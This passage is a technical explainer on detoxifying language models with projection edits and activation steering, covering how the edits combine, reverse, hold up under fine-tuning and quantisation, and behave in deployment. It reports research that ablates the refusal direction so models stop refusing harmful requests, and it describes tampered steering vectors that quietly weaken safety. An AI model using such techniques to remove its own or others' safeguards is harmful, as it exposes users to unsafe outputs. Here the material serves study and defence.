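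For the weight change $W_i$ of each task, they use singular value decomposition to find a matrix $U_i$ whose columns span everything the change can write, and form the projection $P_i = U_iU_i^\top$. If two tasks share a direction exactly, $P_1P_2$ leaves it unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. If the tasks have no overlap in some direction, the eigenvalue is 0. Real tasks never match perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared. An eigenvalue here is a squared cosine, so this means an angle of less than about 23 degrees. With $P_{\text{shared}}$ projecting onto the shared directions, the part to subtract is

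$$W_{\text{unique}} = W_{\text{toxic}} - P_{\text{shared}}W_{\text{toxic}} .$$

Order creeps in here too. For directions that are nearly but not exactly shared, $P_1P_2$ and $P_2P_1$ have slightly different eigenvectors.

They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic text from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts to get one toxicity vector from each dataset. The unrelated vectors came from seven other versions of the model on Hugging Face, trained on material such as physics books, Roman novels and instructions. The last column is the average score on four tests, which cover mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading in several languages.

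| Method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Subtract the whole vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Subtract the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 / 34.7 |
| *Model Surgery* | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The two ability figures in the third row belong to the two toxicity vectors. Removing the shared part made subtraction less harmful to the model's other abilities, so the developer could subtract more, which made it much more effective. *Model Surgery*, the edit to the gate matrices, did about as well overall. The unrelated vectors have to be varied. General ability fell fastest when Damirchi and colleagues used only two of them, and more slowly as they added others.

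This is good evidence that a toxicity edit can preserve the model's existing abilities. The experiment didn't add a second behaviour, but the same step should help when one is added. If a truthfulness vector and a toxicity vector share a direction, subtracting the whole toxicity vector would cancel part of the truthfulness change. Subtracting only the part unique to toxicity would mostly preserve that change.

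### How to test a combination

A developer can find most of these problems with a few runs on the same prompts, scored for toxicity, the second behaviour and text quality.

1. **Run the unmodified model and each change alone.** Suppose toxicity is 48% in the original model, 27% with detoxification and 44% with the truthfulness change. If the two didn't interact, together they would give about $27 + 44 - 48 = 23$%.

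2. **Run both together.** A result of 35% would mean that interference had cost 12 points. The same sum works for truthfulness and perplexity, although it breaks down near zero, where toxicity has no room left to fall. If the result is poor, the developer should try lower strengths and different layers before giving up on the pair.

3. **For weight edits, run both orders.** *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports one error figure that ignores order and another for how much the order matters. It found that combining factual edits with methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge depended mostly on the choice of forgetting method. With more than two edits, several random orders will have to do.

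4. **Try a joint version.** For projections, this means removing the subspace that contains all the directions. For edits made by training, it means training on both goals at once instead of in sequence.

5. **When an edit comes before steering, compute the steering vector again from the edited model.** The edit has changed the activations, so the old vector may no longer point the right way. If the edit removed a toxic direction from every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, the new vector can't overlap with it at all. ProFS edits only the upper layers, so there the developer has to check the overlap.

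6. **Count repeated phrases, and test some behaviours that neither change was meant to affect.** Refusal of harmful requests and agreement with toxic statements belong on that list, since Siu and colleagues saw both shift when they were steering against something else.

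## Undoing a change, and what fine-tuning does to it

A developer may want to reverse a detoxification because it has damaged the text, or because a new customer writes crime fiction. Further training or compression can also weaken a detoxification by accident. Deliberate reversal mostly requires having saved the right numbers. Accidental loss is harder to predict, and the most detailed experiment on it did not measure toxicity.

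### Switching steering off

Steering stops as soon as the software stops changing the activations, but any text generated under steering remains in the conversation. If that text includes five repetitive answers, they will be part of the unsteered model's prompt, and it may produce more like them.

Most software also caches the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Those keys and values came from steered activations, so a developer who switches steering off mid-conversation has to clear the cache and run the text through the model again. Even then, the conversation still contains text generated under steering, so removing every trace requires starting a new one.

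### Getting the original weights back

The simplest way to undo a weight edit is to reload the original checkpoint, the file that holds all the model's weights. The developer can instead store the difference between the original and edited weights and add it back. For a projection edit, this difference is small. With $r = d^\top W$, a single row of numbers, the edit and its reversal are

$$W' = W - d\,r, \qquad W = W' + d\,r .$$

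Knowing $d$ without $r$ isn't enough to undo the edit, because full projection leaves $d^\top W' = 0$. For any row $s$, the matrix $W' + d\,s$ becomes $W'$ after projection. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the lost row was $(2, 3)$, but an original with the row $(200, -7)$ would have given the same edited matrix.

Partial suppression keeps the information. If the edit removes only a fraction $a$ of the component, then $d^\top W' = (1-a)\,r$, so the row is still there at a reduced size. The developer can recover the original from $d$ and $a$ alone:

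$$W = \Big(I + \frac{a}{1-a}\,dd^\top\Big)W' .$$

Multiplying this matrix by $I - a\,dd^\top$ confirms the formula, because the coefficients of $dd^\top$ add up to $\frac{a}{1-a} - a - \frac{a^2}{1-a} = 0$. The factor $a/(1-a)$ is 1 for $a = 0.5$, 9 for $a = 0.9$ and 99 for $a = 0.99$, and it is undefined at $a = 1$.

In practice, rounding limits how accurately this inversion restores the weights. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format with a typical rounding error of about 0.2%. The inversion divides the error along $d$ by $1-a$, so the error grows to roughly 2% of a typical weight at $a = 0.9$ and 20% at $a = 0.99$. Storing $r$ is much safer for strong edits.

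It also takes very little space. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Undoing the removal of one direction from the whole stream requires storing 4,096 numbers for each attention output matrix, 14,336 for each MLP down-projection and one for each of the 128,256 tokens in the embedding table. Including $d$ itself, the total is about 722,000 numbers.

| What the developer stores | Numbers | Size at 16 bits |
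|---|---|---|
| One direction, removed from the whole stream | 0.72 million | 1.4 MB |
| Ten directions per layer, removed from all down-projections | 5.9 million | 12 MB |
| One entire down-projection, as for DINM | 59 million | 117 MB |
| The whole model | 8.0 billion | 16 GB |

Adding the difference back can still leave tiny rounding errors, so a developer who needs an identical model should keep the original file.

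Undoing one of several edits requires accounting for the others. Suppose a developer projects out a toxic direction with $P_1$, then another direction with $P_2$, and later wants to reverse only the toxicity edit. Adding back $P_1W$ would also restore part of the second direction if the two overlap. Adding $(I-P_2)P_1W$ instead reverses only the toxicity edit.

If fine-tuning has added an update $U$ to the edited weights, adding back the stored difference gives $W + U$. The inversion formula also restores $W$, but it multiplies the part of $U$ along $d$ by $1/(1-a)$, a factor of ten at $a = 0.9$, so the stored difference is again the better choice. Even so, $W + U$ is not the model that fine-tuning the original would have produced, because the training fitted $U$ to the edited model.

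### How Glass and colleagues tested folded edits

Glass and colleagues wrote two kinds of steering into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models. One edit suppressed refusal by removing the refusal direction. It removed the direction completely from three Llama models and partly from Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, with a separate strength for each layer. The other amplified a brevity direction to shorten answers.

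They trained every weight of each edited model in two ordinary ways, neither designed to undo the edits. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce 262,144 answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers to prompts and was rewarded for those that a separate reward model scored highly.

The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by a language model. The edit was meant to stop refusals, so a higher figure after training means the edit's effect has faded.

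| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

On average, supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of the refusal edit's effect, and RLHF removed 2%. The apparent total loss in SOLAR is slightly overstated. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited SOLAR the same supervised training, its refusal rate rose from 0.60 to 0.79. After fine-tuning, the edited model still refused less often than that.

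Brevity lasted better through fine-tuning. The edit cut the mean answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and the mean was 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 59.4 after RLHF. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models were as brief as before or briefer, but SOLAR returned to its original length. RLHF without the edit gave a mean of 95.9 tokens, so the edit caused most of the brevity in the RLHF models. Glass and colleagues report no such control for supervised fine-tuning, so the training data may have caused some of those changes in length.

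The RLHF and supervised fine-tuning runs used different data and different numbers of steps (1,024 against about 420), and the main learning rate was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning, so these results don't show that RLHF is less likely to undo edits. Roughly 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers were refusals, only about 260 examples, but they directly taught the model to refuse. In the RLHF runs, the model was shown no written refusals. An edited model that hardly ever refuses also gives the reward model few refusals to encourage, which may be another reason the edit lasted.

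### How refusal returned while the edit stayed in place

Glass and colleagues then checked whether training had reversed the edits themselves. Let $W_0$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the original, edited and fine-tuned versions of the weights. Their recovery ratio compares the strength of the steering direction in each:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_2\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_1\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_0\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_1\rVert}.$$

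A value of 0 means none of the direction's strength has come back, and 1 means all of it has. The mean over all 20 runs was 0.004, and no run reached 0.02. Even after supervised fine-tuning had restored most of the refusals, the mean was only 0.01.

This ratio compares lengths, so it also counts new weights along $d$ that respond to different inputs from the old ones. A stricter measure, the share of the edit that the training update cancelled, averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%. The training changed the weights along $d$ about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction. But where the edit had removed the direction completely, the new weights along $d$ were almost perpendicular to the old ones, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.071.

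Fine-tuning can bring the behaviour back even while the edit remains in place, because later layers can learn to use other information. Suppose a request about weapons normally produces a component of 4 along the refusal direction and 3 along a separate weapons direction. A later neuron reads the refusal component and triggers a refusal. After the edit, that component is 0 and the neuron stays inactive. If fine-tuning makes the neuron read the weapons direction too, its activation rises to 3 and the model refuses again, although no block writes to the refusal direction.

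Glass and colleagues did not establish that this happened. They measured only the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices, so they would have missed changes in the matrices that read the stream. They also measured weights rather than activations, and even a small new row could write a noticeable component along $d$ if it matched something that all harmful requests have in common. Removing $d$ again from the fine-tuned model would help to distinguish these explanations, but they did not try it.

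Fine-tuning can also undo factual edits without changing the edited weights. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. Training only the unedited layers destroyed more edits than training all the layers.

The results of Cheng and colleagues also cast doubt on the common assumption that LoRA disturbs an edit less than full fine-tuning does. Glass and colleagues shared this assumption, so they trained all the weights as the worst case. When Cheng and colleagues edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the success rate fell from 96.6% to 89.4% after full fine-tuning and to 66.5% after LoRA. In Llama 2 7B with 100 edits, full fine-tuning did far more damage. The success rate fell from 86.0% to 22.7%, compared with 76.3% after LoRA. A developer therefore has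 to test the kind of training that users will do.

Glass and colleagues did not test toxicity. If the training data matters as much for toxicity as it seemed to for refusal, forum posts full of insults would undo a detoxification faster than technical manuals would. However, Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of opposing examples, so their results can't be used to estimate how many insults it would take to undo one.

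### Toxicity after further training

Clean training data doesn't guarantee that toxicity stays low. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune six small instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers with no deliberately toxic content. They then tested the models on 2,400 prompts, mostly from RealToxicityPrompts.

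After fine-tuning, the share of toxic outputs rose in five of the six models. It went from 4.1% to 7.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 1.1% to 8.8% in Gemma 2B, above the 5.0% of Gemma's base version. In Llama 2 7B it fell from 6.3% to 5.8%. The classifier detects abuse of particular groups, so these figures probably leave out a lot of ordinary swearing. The models' low starting toxicity came from their developers' training, so the experiment shows how fragile that training was but doesn't show how long a projection edit would last.

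A weight edit can still work after fine-tuning on the same dataset. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* measured how fully models answered harmful requests after fine-tuning on Dolly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.300 for harmfulness without an edit and 0.036 when the researchers had removed weights linked to harmful answers before fine-tuning. The edit made less difference in Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.224 without it and 0.153 with it. These scores measure help with harmful requests, so they are only indirect evidence about insults.

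The most direct evidence on relearning toxic text comes from Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, REPO, permanently changes the weights by training on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier tries to tell from each token's activation which kind of continuation it belongs to, while the language model learns to make the two indistinguishable. The language model minimises

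$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ measures how far its predictions on non-toxic text have moved from the original model's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}}$ is the classifier's error. The minus sign rewards the model for increasing that error.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested whether toxicity would return by fine-tuning the detoxified models on either ten toxic examples or a larger set of non-toxic ones. The paper gives the size of the larger set as both 100 and 1,000. They compared REPO with other training methods, including DPO and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the toxic continuations less likely. Each cell lists the Perspective scores on the challenge prompts after detoxification, after fine-tuning on toxic examples and after fine-tuning on non-toxic ones, in that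 order.

| Method | GPT-2 medium (originally 0.513) | Gemma 2B (originally 0.486) |
|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 / 0.294 / 0.207 | 0.215 / 0.257 / 0.216 |
| DPO | 0.224 / 0.357 / 0.237 | 0.244 / 0.304 / 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 / 0.377 / 0.245 | 0.439 / 0.461 / 0.453 |

Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement in GPT-2 medium and 15% in Gemma, compared with 46% and 25% of DPO's. REPO therefore slows relearning but doesn't prevent it. Fine-tuning on non-toxic examples made little difference, except to DPO on Gemma. These examples came from the same dataset as the detoxification pairs, so this is a milder test than fine-tuning on new material such as Dolly.

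Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tried to undo the weight changes with steering. At each layer, they found the average difference between the original and detoxified models' activations on toxic text, then projected it out of the detoxified model's activations. This raised the toxicity of GPT-2 medium detoxified with REPO from 0.206 to 0.308, but hardly changed Gemma's. The increase shows that the detoxified GPT-2 had kept some of its ability to write toxic text, although anyone who can compute this difference already has the original model and could run that instead.

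They did not test quantisation. None of the methods in their relearning test was a projection edit, so it is still unknown how quickly a model edited with ProFS would relearn toxic text.

### Quantisation

People often run models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights to save memory. Quantisation to $N$ bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\,\mathrm{round}\Big(\frac{w}{\Delta}\Big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

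where the maximum is over a block of weights. The step is 16 times larger at 4 bits than at 8, so small changes to the weights are more likely to disappear.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can reverse unlearning. They trained models to forget news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also protected general ability, the models retained on average 21% of the material at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits made little difference. They explain that these methods change the weights so little that the original and changed values often round to the same number.

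Newer methods avoid much of this. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at 8 or 4 bits, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its unlearning largely persisted at 4 bits on the same news and book data. For factual edits to Llama 3 8B, *Composable Interventions for Language Models* found the steepest losses between 4 and 2 bits. Editing before compressing worked better with the quantisation method GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ.

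A folded projection should mostly survive 4-bit rounding, even though it changes each weight only slightly. Every column of the edited matrix has a component of zero along $d$. Rounding adds an error to each of the column's 4,096 entries, but these errors are largely unrelated to $d$, so they mostly cancel along it. If the largest weight in a block is three times the typical one, the component along $d$ after rounding is about a tenth of a typical weight. The component that the edit removed was usually at least as large as a typical weight, so rounding should bring back only a little random noise. This is an estimate for a single direction, and no published experiment seems to have checked it for toxicity.

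The evidence for steering is better. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, steered two models with about 2 billion weights, Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B, at 8 and 4 bits. At high strength, steering that varied by token removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity. Steering computed at full precision worked in the 4-bit models with no significant loss compared with recomputing it for those models. This agrees with Bhandari and Wade (2026), who found in *Steering Under Compression* that steering vectors from 4-bit and full-precision models had cosine similarities of 0.945 to 0.990. Their vectors controlled sentiment and the length of reasoning.

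Quantisation can also change the toxicity of a model that hasn't been detoxified. Makarov found that 4-bit quantisation raised toxicity by 12% in Granite and, less certainly, by 8% in Gemma. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on another set of prompts, where one 4-bit method cut a Qwen model's toxicity score from 56.5 to 25.6. A developer who quantises a detoxified model and sees its toxicity change therefore needs to quantise the original model too, to tell whether the detoxification has weakened.

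### What to test again after further training

The most useful test compares the original and detoxified models, each before and after the same fine-tuning. Suppose the edit lowers toxicity from 48% to 27%, and after fine-tuning the original model scores 40% and the edited model 36%. The edit's benefit has shrunk from 21 points to 4. Comparing the edited model's 36% with the original 48% would overstate the remaining benefit as 12 points, because fine-tuning alone lowers the original model's toxicity by 8 points.

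All runs need the same prompts, output length and classifier version. They also need enough prompts, because with 100 requests the refusal rates after supervised fine-tuning were uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points either way. The developer should measure perplexity, count repeated phrases and retest harmless requests, since the change may degrade the fine-tuned model more than it did the original.

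Checking that $d^\top W$ is still close to zero will catch a mistake such as loading the wrong file, but Glass and colleagues' results show that it is a weak indicator of the model's behaviour. Measuring the activations along $d$ on toxic and non-toxic text is more informative.

With activation steering, the developer can recompute the vector from the fine-tuned model, which is why Glass and colleagues prefer steering where the software allows it. The old vector may still be a reasonable starting point. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved mathematical reasoning usually kept some benefit when moved between related models. The developer does have to choose the strength again.

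If toxicity returns after a full projection edit, removing the same direction again may not help. Glass and colleagues expect that the returned toxicity would no longer depend on that direction, but they did not test this. A developer can quickly try removing it again and, if that fails, look for new directions in the fine-tuned model. Where possible, finishing the fine-tuning before detoxifying is simpler. If users will run a quantised version, the final tests should use that version and compare it with the original model quantised in the same way.

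## Who controls the change in hosted and downloadable models

How much control a developer has over detoxification depends heavily on how people get access to the model. The developer can recompute a steering vector or retest an edited model only while it has access to the model people are using. Some models run only on their developer's servers, some hosts let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, and some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

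| | Only the developer serves the model | A host lets customers fine-tune it | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who switches the change on | developer | host | publisher for an edit, each user for steering |
| Who varies it by user or request | developer | host, or customers if the host offers a setting | whoever runs the copy |
| Who can inspect it | developer | host | anyone |
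| Who can remove it | developer | host, though customers' training may weaken it | anyone, in their own copy |

### Models that only the developer serves

Steering suits a provider that runs its own model, because the provider controls the software as well as the weights. The provider can steer some accounts more strongly than others, or switch steering off for a customer who writes crime fiction, without storing a second model. Steering vectors for all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 260 kilobytes in total, while an edited copy of the model takes up 16 gigabytes. Ostermann and colleagues consider this reversibility most important where a developer may need to turn a change on or off while the model is in use.

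Customers of a hosted model see only the text it generates. If the provider folds a steering operation exactly into the weights, the output stays the same, so nobody outside the company can tell which method it uses. Customers also can't see whether the provider has changed the steering strength. They can send the same few hundred prompts every month and compare the toxicity scores, which may reveal that something has changed but not what.

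It is unclear whether any major developer uses activation steering to reduce toxic text in its commercial models. The existence of steering software doesn't prove that they do, since researchers use the same software for experiments. Customers can check a model's system card, a document many developers publish about testing and safeguards, and ask the provider.

### Hosted models that customers fine-tune

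When a host offers fine-tuning, it runs the model but customers choose the training data, which can undo a detoxification by accident. Glass and colleagues saw refusals return even though a folded edit was still in the weights, and they recommend that hosts test the model's behaviour after training. They prefer steering to folding an edit into the weights where the inference software allows it, because the host can recompute the steering vector from the fine-tuned model.

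Another reason to expect steering to work better here is that the host can fine-tune the model with steering switched off, so the training has no edit to counteract. The supervised fine-tuning that restored most refusals in Glass and colleagues' edited models raised the average refusal rate of the unedited ones only from 0.90 to 0.94. The unedited models already refused most of the time, so training on examples of refusal could change little. A host that leaves steering on during training would probably lose this advantage.

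Glass and colleagues suggest that recomputing the vector avoids any risk of degradation, but they did not test this, and their experiments covered refusal and brevity. If a customer trains a model on forum insults, the model may learn new kinds of abuse that one average direction captures poorly. The host also has to choose the steering strength again. Testing five strengths on the 1,199 challenge prompts, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens each, means generating about three million tokens. This takes little compute for one model but a lot for a host that repeats it for thousands of customers.

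Glass and colleagues add in a footnote that this "diminishes usefulness for closed-weight model providers". They probably mean that folding is less useful to a company that already controls how its model runs.

### Models that anyone can download

A publisher can put a steering vector in a file beside the weights, but whoever runs the model has to load it. The model works without the file, so leaving it out produces no error message. Users also need software that supports steering, and they have to apply the vector at the right layers and tokens with the right sign and strength. People who upload compressed or merged versions of the model may copy only the weights.

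An edit folded into the model's parameters is saved in the checkpoint, so anyone who loads the file gets the detoxified model, even if they never read the documentation. The stand-alone version of ITI works the same way. Projection edits are the easiest to distribute because they leave the architecture unchanged. An additive offset needs a bias, and software written for a model without biases may reject the file or ignore the extra numbers.

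However, anyone who can alter the weights can get around the edit by fine-tuning the model, steering it back towards toxic text, or downloading the original if the publisher has released that too. Glass and colleagues note that someone with unrestricted access can trivially remove all of a model's safety filters by fine-tuning it for that purpose. The publisher also can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded. A folded edit therefore only sets the model's default behaviour, but this still helps against accidental insults because many people will run the model unchanged.

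### What steering costs on a shared server

Steering at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B adds only about 260,000 operations per token to roughly 16 billion, so the difficulty is in the software. Sun and colleagues point out that optimised inference systems usually expect a fixed sequence of computations. An edited model follows that sequence, but engineers have to adapt the system to run a steered one.

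One example is the CUDA graph, a recording of the operations a graphics card performs for one step. The server saves time by replaying the recording instead of launching each operation separately, but ordinary Python steering code doesn't run during the replay. In *vLLM Hook v1*, Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. By default, the plug-in includes steering in the recording, and they report only a small slowdown.

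In *vLLM.hook*, Ko and Chen (2026) timed Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Generation on vLLM took about 2.7 seconds with or without steering, while steering with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use, took 25.1 seconds, so nearly all of the gap must come from vLLM's faster engine. Their steering vector improved instruction following, but subtracting a toxicity vector of the same size at the same layers would take the same time.

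Serving users with different settings takes more care. To use the graphics card efficiently, a server combines tokens from many requests into one forward pass. Suppose a pass contains 40 tokens from a child's new question and one token from each of two answers to adults. Only the first 40 activations should change. If token $t$ belongs to request $r(t)$, the server has to compute

$$h_t' = h_t - \alpha_{r(t)}\,v_{r(t)},$$

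with a strength of zero for the adults. PyPI's *vLLM-Lens* page describes how a UK government plug-in does this. (PyPI is the main public index of Python packages.) The plug-in reads where each request begins and ends in the combined batch, then changes only the activations that belong to the request.

Servers often cache the attention keys and values of a system prompt and reuse them for every user with that prompt. If steering covers the prompt, reusing an adult's unsteered cache for a child would leave part of the child's context unsteered. The operator has to keep a separate cache for each steering setting or leave the shared prompt unsteered for everyone.

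Methods that run the model more than once, such as Toxification Reversal, use far more compute. On a full server, the two prefixed copies of the text take up capacity that other requests could use, so the number of users the server can handle might fall by as much as two thirds.

### Switching a weight edit on for some users

A host can also vary some weight edits by request. A projection edit that removes perpendicular toxic directions $d_1,\dots,d_k$ of length one can be written as

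$$W' = W + BA,$$

where the columns of $B$ are the vectors $-d_i$ and the rows of $A$ are $d_i^\top W$. A LoRA adapter has exactly this form. The host can therefore keep the original weights in memory and apply an edit such as ProFS only to the requests that need it.

The *LoRA Adapters* documentation for vLLM, an open-source inference engine, describes choosing an adapter for each request "with minimal overhead". vLLM can also do this when it runs as a server behind the interface that many applications already use. SGLang, another open-source engine, allows eight adapters in a batch by default, counting the unmodified model as one.

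SGLang lets adapters change the attention output and MLP down-projection matrices, but its list of supported matrices doesn't include the embedding table. ProFS would fit, since it changes only down-projections. Removing a direction from the whole residual stream might not, because that also involves editing the embedding table. Additive offsets don't fit, because an ordinary adapter has no bias. Nobody seems to have published a test of a toxicity edit served as an adapter, so a host should first check that the adapter gives the same output as the edited checkpoint.

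### Which inference software can steer

Ko and colleagues state that, as of November 2026, vLLM itself doesn't support modifying activations. It has a built-in feature for reading them, which helps with computing a vector or monitoring a model but cannot steer it. Ko and Chen surveyed more than 600 conference papers on methods that use a model's internal state and estimated that this feature covers about 12% of them. They were promoting their own plug-in, which they say covers 100%, but the built-in feature's limited coverage helps explain why a method that works in a paper may not run on a company's servers.

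People often use *llama-server* to run downloaded models on their own computers. According to its Debian manual, the program has built-in options for loading one or more steering vectors, called control vectors in the manual, and for setting their strengths and the range of layers they apply to.

| Software | Steering | Who gets which setting |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone | not supported | – |
| vLLM with IBM's plug-in | plug-in provides it | can differ by request |
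| vLLM with vLLM-Lens | plug-in provides it | can differ by request |
| SGLang | operator writes the code and attaches it at launch | same for everyone unless that code separates requests |
| llama-server | built in, chosen at launch | same for everyone |

With SGLang, the operator has to write the function that changes the activations and should check that it still runs when the server replays CUDA graphs. vLLM-Lens is fast, but new kinds of intervention, probably including gated steering, require editing its source code. Version 1 of IBM's plug-in works only with vLLM's newer "V2" model runner, so an operator has to retest steering after every upgrade. A projection edit stored in the checkpoint needs none of these steering features and runs on all of this software.

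### Vectors and checkpoints from other people

Someone can tamper with a shared steering vector so that it still has its advertised effect but also weakens other safety behaviour, as Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026). Their vectors controlled language and formatting, but recipients of toxicity vectors should be equally cautious.

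Anyone who receives a steering vector should ask who made it and for which exact model version. They also need the example texts, the code, the layers and token positions, and the recommended strength, so that they can recompute the vector and compare the two. A match proves only that the vector came from those texts, so Aidakhmetov and colleagues warn against relying on it. Reading the texts and checking the advertised behaviour may not reveal a problem either.

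The recipient therefore has to compare the model's other behaviours with and without the vector, at the recommended strength. The most important test is whether the model still refuses harmful requests, but agreement with toxic statements about groups, honesty and ordinary helpfulness are worth testing too. As a precaution, the recipient can also project the refusal direction out of the vector. In the experiments by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, this reversed about 82% of the loss of safety without harming ordinary behaviour. If a toxicity vector overlaps with refusal, this might also make the vector less effective, so the recipient should measure toxicity again afterwards.

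If the original checkpoint is available, the recipient can check an edited one more directly by subtracting one set of weights from the other to see which matrices changed. For a projection edit with two directions per layer, each difference should have rank two, apart from rounding, and $d^\top W'$ should be close to zero for each published direction $d$, where $W'$ is the edited matrix. Unexplained changes elsewhere are a reason to reject the file. The behavioural tests are still necessary because an edit can have the promised form but use a harmful direction.

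### A chat service with adult and child users

Consider a company that runs an 8-billion-weight model on vLLM. Adults may discuss abusive language or write fiction that contains it, but the company wants much less of it in answers to children. It decides that on its test conversations for children, at most 2% of answers may be toxic and at most 2% may be badly repetitive. It also requires the model to answer at least 95% of harmless questions as well as before. Suppose its tests give these results:

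| Setting for child accounts | Toxic | Repetitive | Harmless questions answered as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 6% | 1% | 100% |
| Projection edit, as an adapter | 3% | 1% | 98% |
| Constant steering | 1% | 7% | 85% |
| Gated steering | 1% | 2% | 97% |

The company should steer the model for children, using the gate, and leave it unsteered for adults. The adapter would have been the better choice if it had reached 2% toxicity, because vLLM supports adapters directly and the company would not have to write and maintain the gate. Running a separate edited model for children would also work, but it would need another 16 gigabytes of memory and split the traffic into two smaller, less efficient batches.

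The company's server has to set the steering strength based on the user's account. vLLM-Lens reads steering instructions from extra fields in each request, and IBM's plug-in also accepts settings by request. If the public interface passed these fields through, a child could switch the steering off. The server should remove them from incoming requests and use the child setting whenever it doesn't know the user's age. The tests should include conversations of realistic length and questions such as why a racial slur is harmful, which a pupil may need to ask for homework.

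Steering can also fail dangerously, because if an update stops the plug-in from loading, the model still answers children, but without steering. The company can have the server compare activations with steering on and off at start-up and reject requests from child accounts if the activations don't differ as expected.

As another safeguard, the company could build a projection edit into the main weights and, for adults, load an adapter that adds the removed component back. If the adapter failed to load, adults would get the milder model and children would still have some protection. With either arrangement, the company needs separate safeguards for dangerous advice and sexual content, which a toxicity score may not detect.

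### A publisher of open weights

Suppose a non-profit organisation wants to publish a similar model for anyone to use. It can't know who will run the model or with what software, and it expects people to fine-tune and compress it. A steering file would help only people who found it and could use it, so the organisation should build the change into the weights, using a projection edit because the model has no bias terms.

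A developer releasing a downloadable model should compute the edit after its own fine-tuning and test both the full-precision and 4-bit versions. It should also fine-tune the edited model on one or two ordinary datasets to estimate how much of the reduction in toxicity is likely to remain after users fine-tune it. If the edited model fails these tests, a training method such as REPO is another option that produces an ordinary checkpoint.

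The documentation should list the edited layers and the directions, the toxicity and text quality before and after the edit, and the classifier version. It should tell users to retest toxicity after any further training, as Glass and colleagues recommend. Publishing the directions makes it slightly easier to steer the model towards abuse, but anyone with the weights and a few hundred example pairs could compute similar directions.

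Whether an organisation should also release the original weights depends on its purpose. If it mainly wants to spare ordinary users unexpected insults, it can publish both versions and make the edited one the default. Researchers can then check the edit, and people who need the original don't have to undo it. Neither a folded edit nor a steering file will stop determined users from producing abuse, so an organisation that needs to stop them would have to keep the weights private and host the model itself.
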